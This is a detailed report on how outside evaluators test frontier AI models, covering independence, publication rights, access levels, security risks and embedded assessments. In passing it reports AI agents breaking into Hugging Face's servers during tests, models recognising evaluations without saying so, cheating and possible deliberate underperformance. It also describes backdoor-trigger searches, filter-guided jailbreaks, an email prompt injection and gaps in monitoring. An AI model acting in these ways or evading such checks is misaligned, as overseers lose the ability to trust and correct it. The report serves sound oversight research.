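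These are searching questions, and OpenAI says it wants assessors to "reach their own conclusions", but the company wrote the list. An assessor who suspected a danger outside the four areas would need permission to pursue it, or a contract that already allowed it.

A developer can also weaken a test just by seeing its questions. If testers send their questions through the developer's servers and the developer keeps a copy, it could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' private information needs as much protection as model owners' does, and that current methods are especially poor at protecting it. OpenAI says it has given some assessors access without data retention where they needed it.

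### Other interests

A tester may own shares in the developer, have worked there recently or hope to work there soon. A testing company may also sell a product that fixes the problems it finds.

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the public launch, in San Diego, of the group of that name. The group tried to set a minimum standard for outside testers' independence, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman criticised the standard's check on testers' employment. Somebody who left a developer last month, or who will start there next month, could pass that check.

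Brundage and colleagues would fill this gap with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Good evaluators are already scarce, and cooling-off periods temporarily exclude former employees, who often know the systems best. Disclosure is less restrictive, but readers have to work out how much a declared interest matters. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, has provisions for both.

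### The right to publish

In an unusually frank note to its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that it had done the evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post.

METR had an informal understanding that the review would look for confidential information, not approve METR's conclusions. It says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result, and that it was free to publish the parts that depended only on information that had become public. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* makes a similar disclaimer about METR's work in general.

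Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers may use their results for non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that isn't public by the planned publication date, and anything the testers created or discovered by using that version.

Suppose a tester finds in April that a reduced-safeguard model can plan a break-in, and OpenAI launches the model in May with its normal safeguards. Because the public never gets the version the tester used, the clause, read literally, keeps the finding confidential even after the launch, unless OpenAI approves its disclosure.

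One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so a tester could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and individual contracts may differ. It also points out that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published work after OpenAI reviewed it.

Developers have good reasons to see a report before the public does. A detailed account of an unfixed jailbreak could help criminals. Testers may also reveal a trade secret without realising it, and developers will share less with them if they fear this. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check for accidental disclosures. Outside testers also make mistakes. When OpenAI tested Claude, its automatic grader misjudged some of the answers. OpenAI says that its own reviews of outside testers'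 reports cover factual accuracy as well as confidentiality.

These reasons justify letting a company review the report, but not necessarily giving it a veto. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while protecting the auditor's conclusions from undue influence. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators could receive a full report that includes secrets, while the public gets a redacted version. Without such rules, they argue, readers can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

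Security and trade secrets are also better reasons for a review by engineers and lawyers than for one by a communications team. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence that a developer can hold broad powers and use them sparingly, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a tester concluded that a nearly finished product was too dangerous to release.

Under OpenAI's September principles, companies would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and could request redactions. This would give developers less control than the right of approval in the 2025 excerpts, although a company can still write stricter terms into a contract.

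Delaying publication to allow time for repairs is normal in computer security and protects users from attackers who would read the report, but the delay needs a fixed end. If testers find a flaw two weeks before a launch and have to wait 90 days, customers will use the product for almost 11 weeks before they hear about the flaw. Some faults, such as a model's tendency to deceive, may have no quick repair, and an open-ended delay would then let the developer block publication. The tester could instead disclose promptly that a serious problem exists and publish the details later.

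### Six hard cases

The table compares six kinds of outside tester. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a particular contract could change any of them.

| Tester | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can stop publication | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | The developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Wants more work |
| Investor's red team | The investor | Mostly the investor | The investor, and often the developer | Profits if the developer does well |
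| Rival laboratory | The rival | Mostly the rival | Depends on the agreement | Competes with the developer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access it gets | Depends on the agreement | The government may also be a customer or an opponent |
| Non-profit under a confidentiality agreement | Donors | The non-profit, within the access it gets | The developer, at least for confidential material | Needs access next time |
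| Uninvited researcher | An employer, a grant or nobody | The researcher | Nobody in advance | May want attention or a reward |

A paid contractor can be skilled and honest, but the client, not the contractor, usually tells the public what the work showed. For example, Trajectory Labs reported possible breaks in Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards, and Anthropic dismissed them. A contractor with a firm right to publish could add its own interpretation, and outsiders could compare it with the client's.

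Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and its red team has tested OpenAI's models. Transformer reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would also give Microsoft access to its most capable models as part of closer work on cybersecurity. Because Microsoft sells products built on these models, it has a strong reason to find their faults in private but less reason to publicise them, since a damaging report would hurt its investment and products. Its tests are therefore more useful to engineers than to members of the public seeking reassurance. A harsh public assessment from Microsoft would be especially credible, because it would go against the company's interests.

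A rival laboratory has largely the opposite incentives, so its praise is more convincing than its criticism. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by reporting in 2025 that Anthropic's models beat its own on some tests. But when two companies test each other's models, each also has a reason to restrain its criticism, because it knows the other is about to publish a report too.

Government institutes need the developer's cooperation, though not its money. OpenAI describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. In six hours of expert red-teaming, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. It then couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer argued that outside testing has limited value if the testers can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no obligation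 to listen to them. An institute with only a voluntary agreement can publish a critical finding, as UK AISI did, but it can't compel the company to provide what it needs for the next test.

Governments have interests too. In April 2026, the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while another part of the same government had an agreement to test the company's models. Politicians and officials also choose who runs the institutes. Transformer relayed a report that the Commerce Department had dropped Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's next director after onboarding had begun. A strict cooling-off rule might also have excluded Burns, depriving CAISI of someone who had seen two leading developers from the inside.

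METR, a non-profit, accepts confidentiality in return for access. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduced-safeguard model, the model's unedited written reasoning and reports of internal incidents, none of which an uninvited researcher gets. METR can refuse the developer's money, but it could not do the same work without this access, so it still depends on the developer in a way its financial accounts would not show.

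Researchers who test a system without the developer's invitation can publish most freely, but they usually have the least to report. Anyone can attack a public chatbot and post the result. However, these researchers see only the product with its safeguards on, cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and may lose their account partway through testing.

### Safe harbour

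Companies commonly forbid customers to get around a product's safeguards. This rule makes sense for stopping criminals, but it also prohibits red-teaming the safeguards. A well-meaning researcher may therefore be banned, sued for breach of contract or, in some countries, charged under a computer misuse law. Invited testers can avoid much of this risk. For example, OpenAI switched off its system for banning abusive accounts when UK AISI tested its safeguards.

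A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. A company can make this promise in its terms of use, or a legislature can write it into law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers and policymakers create "targeted" safe harbours for safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices.

The case for safe harbour is that without it, researchers would avoid useful tests or keep quiet about what they found, while criminals would carry on regardless. Safe harbour would help uninvited researchers most, since they have no contract with the developer to protect them.

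Opponents can reply that an attacker who gets caught will claim to be a researcher, and that the developer often can't tell from a transcript whether that's true. Even an honest researcher who extracts instructions for a weapon creates a copy that someone else could steal. Another risk is what Brundage and colleagues call a "liability gap". If the law protected careless auditors as well as careful ones, people harmed by a model that an auditor had wrongly approved might have nobody to sue.

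Conditions could deal with many of these objections. Researchers might have to register before testing, stop once they had shown that a flaw existed, delete dangerous material, and report the flaw privately before publishing it. But if the developer decides who may register, it is again choosing its own testers, so it would be better for an outside body to decide. A company's promise also covers only the company's own complaints. If a researcher's test caused an agent to break into somebody else's website, the developer could not waive the owner's complaint.

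### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers who work with a developer also depend on employees who will talk to them. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safe this was for employees.

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their roles. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation into how its agents, while under test that summer, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

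OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it referred to "a thorough investigation" and violations of "clear policies". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI also said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

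The three published a four-page letter on 8 October denying wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article in September about concerns over the company's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.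 Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be partly right if he told METR something he considered necessary and the company considered off limits. That wouldn't explain Wang's case, and OpenAI has published no evidence that would let anyone check. Employers often have legitimate reasons not to discuss individual staff, but the same silence would also protect an employer that had acted badly.

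The damage to outside testing could be similar whoever is right. OpenAI's willingness to share internal incidents during METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol had reassured METR. Employees who don't know what they may tell an assessor will probably tell it less, and the assessor may never learn what it missed. A written agreement on what staff can share, made before the work starts, would protect both the employees and the company's secrets. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and in November chose it as one of four organisations for embedded assessments. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the programme falls far short of what the company had promised.

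### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues want to replace one-off arrangements with a profession of auditors. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use, because a company can test a model well and still protect the model's weights poorly or ignore the test results.

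The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers whose models are within about a year of the best.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
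- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level was technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026.

A level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-2 audit could find serious problems that an AAL-1 audit of the same company had missed. The levels would also make reports easier to compare, because a reader could see that an assessment based mainly on a developer's answers to a questionnaire provided less assurance than one in which the auditors had checked the answers.

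Brundage and colleagues borrow heavily from other industries. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse outside testers access. They also suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed American companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

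Financial auditing also shows what could go wrong with AI auditing. Companies generally pay their own financial auditors, and the US Congress created the oversight board in 2002 only after major accounting scandals. AI auditors also have far fewer settled standards than financial auditors, who check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to develop. Even a perfectly independent auditor who applies a weak standard will still approve a company with weak practices. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

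AI systems also change much faster than annual accounts. Under the proposal, each finding would have conditions attached and would lapse automatically when they no longer held, for example after a major change to the safeguards. Auditors would occasionally review slow-moving matters in depth, such as how the company makes decisions, and would run continuous automated checks on the product.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from a larger market for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. The paper lists these affiliations on its first page. Demand could grow quickly if insurers or government buyers required audits, or if the law did, as some lawmakers now intend. Brundage and colleagues warn that the supply of auditors must then expand without a loss of quality.

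## How much access testers need and how the model is protected

A tester can be fully independent and still miss a danger because the developer gave it too little to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers, testers and governments can describe an arrangement in the same terms. (The AAL levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are a separate scale, for the confidence an audit can support.)

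### The model, the information and the time

Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the outputs. This can include access to earlier checkpoints, a version with reduced safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, and a switch that turns the filters off. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and some control over them. Testers can train the model further on their own data, change how it picks the next word, and see the probability it gives to each candidate word. White-box access lets them read and alter all of the model's internal activity. It also gives them gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the model would change the output.

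Developers can give testers brief or detailed information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. For test results, the least a developer can offer is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A fuller account would give methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

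This information helps testers interpret a failure. If a model does badly on virology questions although its training data contained a lot of virology, the testers should suspect their own prompts. If the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) tell it to avoid virology, the failure may not reflect the model's ability.

Deeper access to the model can save time. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question with probability p = 30%. Testers who can only collect answers need a sample of about

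1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.03² ≈ 900

to measure p to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. Testers who can see the probabilities can read off 30% from a single answer. The saving is smaller for a model that reasons at length first, because each run of reasoning may lead to a different probability.

Neither extra time nor deeper access fully makes up for a lack of the other. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone, however long testers have, and a team with one week is unlikely to get through a thousand pages of internal reports.

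### What each level lets testers find

| Level | What testers get | Tests it makes possible | False negatives it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access to several versions, raw reasoning, basic information | Capability tests without refusals, and comparisons with filters on and off | A refusal or a filter that looks like inability |
| AL2 | Also further training, word probabilities, filter responses and detailed test methods | Retraining to bring out abilities, and better-aimed attacks on filters | Abilities that prompts alone don't bring out |
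| AL3 | Also all internals, gradients, the filters themselves, and full internal reports | Searches for hidden triggers, and direct changes to the model's internal activity | Behaviour behind a rare trigger, and underperformance that the model doesn't mention |

METR's work on GPT-5 shows what testers can do with little more than outputs and answers from the developer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Both checks have limits, because a model may leave things out of its written reasoning and a company may be wrong about its own model.

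Even at AL1, Charnock and colleagues would give testers the design of the safeguard filters and figures on how well they perform, which is more than the level's name suggests.

The most important addition at AL2 is probably the ability to train the model further. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always remove every refusal, as Anthropic's early version of Mythos 5.1 showed. Testers who can train the model on their own examples can try to remove the remaining refusals, which gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. This also shows what customers could do to a model if the developer lets them retrain it.

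A tester who learns only that a filter blocked a request knows little about why. If the filter also returns a score, and the score drops from 0.97 to 0.61 after a change of wording, the tester knows to try more changes of that kind.

AL3 matters most for flaws that ordinary use almost never reveals. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves only when it reads a particular four-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years. Testers can use gradients to direct the search towards likely phrases, although this doesn't guarantee success. White-box testers can also look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance, so they don't have to rely on its written output.

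The evidence for AL3 comes mainly from models whose weights are public. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. The methods should carry over to closed models, which work in broadly similar ways, but nobody had shown how much white-box testing would add to a test of the most capable systems.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or cases where the release decision depends on the result. They link the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. The Code requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term. They read the Code as requiring at least AL1, but acknowledge that others could read it differently.

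By these standards, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was mostly at AL1. Besides the two versions of the model and its raw reasoning, METR (2026) lists updated answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up the model in OpenAI's coding software. Without the guide, testers might need days to get the model working as well as it does for OpenAI's own engineers.

### How long testers get

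The EU Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, describes the same period as "often necessary" for substantially new systems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* includes both passages in its list of published testing periods. Its author, miclchen, drafted it with Claude and then spot-checked it. The weekday figures below are conversions.

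| Model and release | Tester | Testing period | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | about 15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | about 10 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | 6 | miclchen |
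| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | 10 | Anthropic |

Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1, the lowest access level, and none of these six tests lasted that long. METR tested even GPT-5 for only about three weeks, though it received the model four weeks before release.

The table covers only disclosed periods, and longer ones may exist. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their longest outside tests in 2025. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. If xAI's answer is right, its test exceeded the Code's figure, which Charnock and colleagues believed no company had done. But xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders can't check the claim.

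A short testing period also matters less for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and UK AISI could compare the two without developing a new method.

One drawback of long tests is that the developer may change the model considerably before they finish. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version. Starting early and then repeating a few of the tests on the release version seems a sensible compromise.

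METR's two assessments of Anthropic's Mythos models show how limited time and information make conclusions less certain. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through Anthropic's programming interface. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, so the tasks couldn't measure the limit of its abilities. In the excerpt that Anthropic published, METR said the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information.

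METR reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's card, METR also used a source it could not disclose to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. This may well have improved METR's judgement, but readers can't evaluate that source themselves.

UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The institute had run cyber range tests on Claude Opus 5, released a few weeks earlier. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, but that doesn't fully explain why UK AISI couldn't test it, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the institute test it. The British government said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

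### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo had less testing time than those dates suggest.

In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement that the testing should not count as evidence "for or against" the model's alignment.

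So the reason was both the model's awareness and the time needed to deal with it. More days with the same tests would not have helped much.

UK AISI, with three working days, did report results. It found no cases in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged safety research, while warning that the model might behave differently in a test. Its figures show how misleading a black-box measure of awareness can be:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
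|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.0% of interactions | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 72% of the time | 80% |
| Recognised a single interaction as a test | 12.5% of the time | 45.5% |

Counting how often a model says it is being tested can understate how well it recognizes tests. In UK AISI's testing, Opus 4.6 made such remarks much less often than Opus 4.5, but it was better at identifying tests when asked directly. Anthropic, which can inspect the model's internals, also found that it often recognized tests without saying so. Apollo, unlike UK AISI, saw frequent remarks, presumably because the two used different tests.

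Apollo's decision was reasonable. A clean result would have appeared in the system card next to Apollo's name, and many readers would have given it too much weight. UK AISI's choice to publish with warnings is also defensible, because its question was narrower and it had older models for comparison.

### What developers risk by giving access

Developers often cite security as a reason to restrict access. The most detailed public account of the risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including some from AI developers and evaluation organisations. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The report covers closed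 models and private testers, not government regulators.

It describes seven categories of risk:

- Model theft means that somebody gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training another model on large numbers of the original's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used the second method.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. American prosecutors have accused a former Google employee of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres.
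- Model manipulation changes the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, and affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
- A jailbreak or safety bypass gets around the safeguards of a model that stays the same. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data.
- Accidental exposure needs no attacker. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.
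- Credential compromise means that an attacker steals a legitimate user's login. Attackers did this in 2025 with access tokens for a sales chatbot, and took large volumes of customer data.
- Access persistence means that an account still works after the test is over.

Most of these examples are unrelated to outside testing, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge. The closest is LLaMA, whose weights Meta gave to researchers. The report is therefore better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often testers cause harm.

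The Access–Risk Matrix pairs these seven categories, plus "weaponisation" as a possible outcome, with eight types of access. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without this access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes little. The ratings are the experts' judgements and don't estimate how likely an attack is.

The riskiest type is write access to the model's internals, which includes further training:

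| Risk | Rating | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Somebody takes a copy with its safety training removed |
| Capability reconstruction | Not applicable | – |
| Model manipulation | High | Somebody poisons the model or plants a backdoor |
| Jailbreak | High | Further training undoes the refusals |
| Weaponisation | High | An attacker uses a planted backdoor to cause harm |
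| Accidental exposure | Medium | An experiment changes the model in ways nobody intended |
| Credential compromise | Medium | A stolen login leads to wider privileges |
| Access persistence | High | Somebody keeps changing the model after the test |

Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary question-and-answer access as high risk only for jailbreaks. They rate read access to the model's internals, which could include the weights, as high risk for theft and accidental exposure.

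This row appears to conflict with Charnock and colleagues, who put further training in AL2 and consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers without significant security risks. This is partly because the row covers two different arrangements. A tester who can write directly to the weights that customers use could do enormous damage. A tester who uploads examples and questions a retrained copy on the developer's servers cannot affect customers, provided the copy stays separate and the developer deletes it afterwards. Removing the refusals may also be the purpose of the test.

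The two reports also use AL3 differently. Hurel and colleagues include full access to the weights, while Charnock and colleagues would let testers work with the internals through an interface, without moving the weights. A developer that rejects AL3 as too dangerous may have a good case against full weight access but a weak one against access through an interface.

The matrix lacks a separate row for models with reduced safeguards. Querying such a model is technically black-box access, but a criminal would gain far more from its answers than from the public product's.

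### Protecting the model, step by step

A developer has to protect the model's weights, its own trade secrets, and hazardous information, such as a working jailbreak or instructions for a weapon. The same protections don't suit all three. For example, keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't protect a dangerous answer that a tester has saved on a laptop.

The first step is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their work requires. A team that tests hacking needs the hacking safeguards off, but it usually doesn't need the training data, and the biology safeguards can usually stay on. This limits what a thief could get from any one tester. It can also narrow the test, because testers who notice something unexpected have to ask for more access and may lose days waiting. Charnock and colleagues recommend a named contact at the developer, which would shorten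 the wait.

Hurel and colleagues propose that developers run security checks on individual testers and assess their organisation's defences before sharing anything with it. These checks make sense for a model with reduced safeguards. However, they favour large contractors over small research groups, which may have better ideas but no security department.

The testers then get temporary accounts that expire on an agreed date and require both a password and a physical security key. The expiry date reduces the risk from stolen logins. As a made-up example, suppose ten organisations have access, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing a working login to an attacker. If the accounts stay open all year, the chance that at least one organisation loses its login is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If each account works for only four weeks, the chance falls to about 0.8%.

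The developer logs activity during the test so that it can spot a tester copying thousands of answers and investigate a leak later. This can conflict with the testers' independence, because reviewing sessions and patterns of queries, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, could expose the testers' private questions to the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU Code bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the testers' express permission. Google DeepMind said it kept no inputs or outputs from its outside tests in 2025, and Anthropic used settings that prevented storage.

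A workable compromise is to record who connected, when, how much they used and which files they opened, but not what they asked. These records would reveal crude copying or a login from an unexpected country, but would probably miss a patient thief who stayed within the normal limits.

Testers can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room at the developer's premises, where they cannot take copies. Regulators in finance and medicine already work in similar ways. A reading room suits training records and internal test reports but is less practical for running a model thousands of times. Travel also uses up some of an already short testing period.

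Testers can study a model's internals without holding the weights if the developer builds a suitable interface. They might send a prompt and ask for the model's activity at a particular layer, or upload training examples and receive access to the retrained copy. The computation runs on the developer's servers, and testers receive only the results. Those results can still reveal information about the model, and researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and design. The developer may therefore need to limit the number of requests or the detail in each answer.

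A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, goes further by hiding the program and data inside it even from the machine's owner. In principle, the developer could put in the model, the testers could put in their questions, and only an agreed result would come out. This would protect both sides' trade secrets. A related idea, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing the data behind it.

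These tools are not ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues note that they need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves also make it harder to explore, because testers who have agreed in advance to see only a final score can't read a strange transcript and follow it up, which is how many useful findings begin.

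After the test, the developer closes the testers' accounts and checks that they no longer work, and the testers delete whatever they agreed not to keep. Hazardous findings need their own rules because they may be the most dangerous material the testers hold. Hurel and colleagues suggest that testers report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. Developers can also remove hazardous details from reports, or give the full version only to testers with strong security.

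Contracts can protect some of what technology can't, such as what testers remember. A specialist who works with three rival companies may accidentally tell one how another solved a problem. Hurel and colleagues' list of controls includes non-compete clauses, but a broad clause could stop an expert with rare skills from testing other companies' models. A duty to keep specific information secret would restrict testing less.

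### Does security justify narrow access?

The best argument for narrow access is that some losses, such as the theft of a model's weights, are permanent, whereas a developer can fix a jailbreak. Testers are also attractive targets, since a small non-profit with access to several companies' models may have weaker defences than any of those companies. The models that most need deep testing would also be the worst to lose, so giving testers more access to riskier models increases both the benefit and the danger.

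Supporters of more access reply that developers can control most of these risks, as other industries already do. Charnock and colleagues argue that the remaining danger from AL2 is small. They are probably right when the weights never leave the developer's servers. They have less support for AL3, since nobody had tried it with outside testers on a closed model. Neither side has good data on how well the protections work in practice, and Hurel and colleagues call for records of real tests to check their own ratings against.

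Security is a good reason not to hand over weights and a fair reason to limit who may use a reduced-safeguard model, but it is a poor reason to give testers only three days. In the invented example above, cutting each test from four weeks to three working days would lower the chance of a stolen login from about 0.8% to about 0.1%. That is a small gain, and the shorter test may have time to find only obvious problems. Release schedules and the staff time needed to support testers explain short test periods better than security does.

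If a developer refuses testers access on security grounds without explaining why, outsiders can't tell whether the danger is real or an excuse. The refusal would be easier to judge if the developer named the risk and explained why the usual protections would not contain it. The matrix gives developers and testers a shared vocabulary for that discussion.

Testers cannot answer some questions even with complete access to the model, such as whether a model that seems better behaved has only learned to avoid detection. METR called this "impossible to validate" in a traditional test before release, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR had met a similar limit with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, when it found that a convincing assessment of whether a model could sabotage its own developer might require working much more closely with that developer. Testers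 would need to see the training process, the monitoring and the incident records, which in practice is close to an employee's access.

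## Outside evaluators working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The fullest account is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which proposes giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could in theory work remotely, but working on site makes it easier for them to question staff and for the company to protect its secrets.

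### What evaluators can examine from inside

Outsiders who test a model through an interface can see how it responds to their requests, but not what the developer's staff use it for, which servers it can reach, or who gets the alert when it misbehaves. Developers now use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and help train other models, often long before release. A model that is never released may get no outside testing, because a planned launch is usually what prompts a test.

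Charnock and colleagues would start with three subjects, one of which is the monitoring of internal AI agents. Evaluators can check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how often the monitors recognise harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reads the alerts in time. A developer's own figures can be falsely reassuring. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but some of its monitors did not run on the hacking tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator inside the company could have asked which activities the figure left out. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the later stages of its monitoring, in which alerts are summarised and people review them.

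Evaluators could also examine the limits on agents, including their sandboxes, permissions and passwords. As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded evaluators who had tried this.

The third subject is the model's alignment throughout its life, including during training. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The final checkpoint may also look better than earlier ones, because a tendency to scheme can grow during training and then become hard to detect if the model learns to describe its reasoning in innocent terms or stops writing it down. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Testers who receive only the last checkpoint can measure where such a trend ended, but they can't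 trace it to the training data that caused it.

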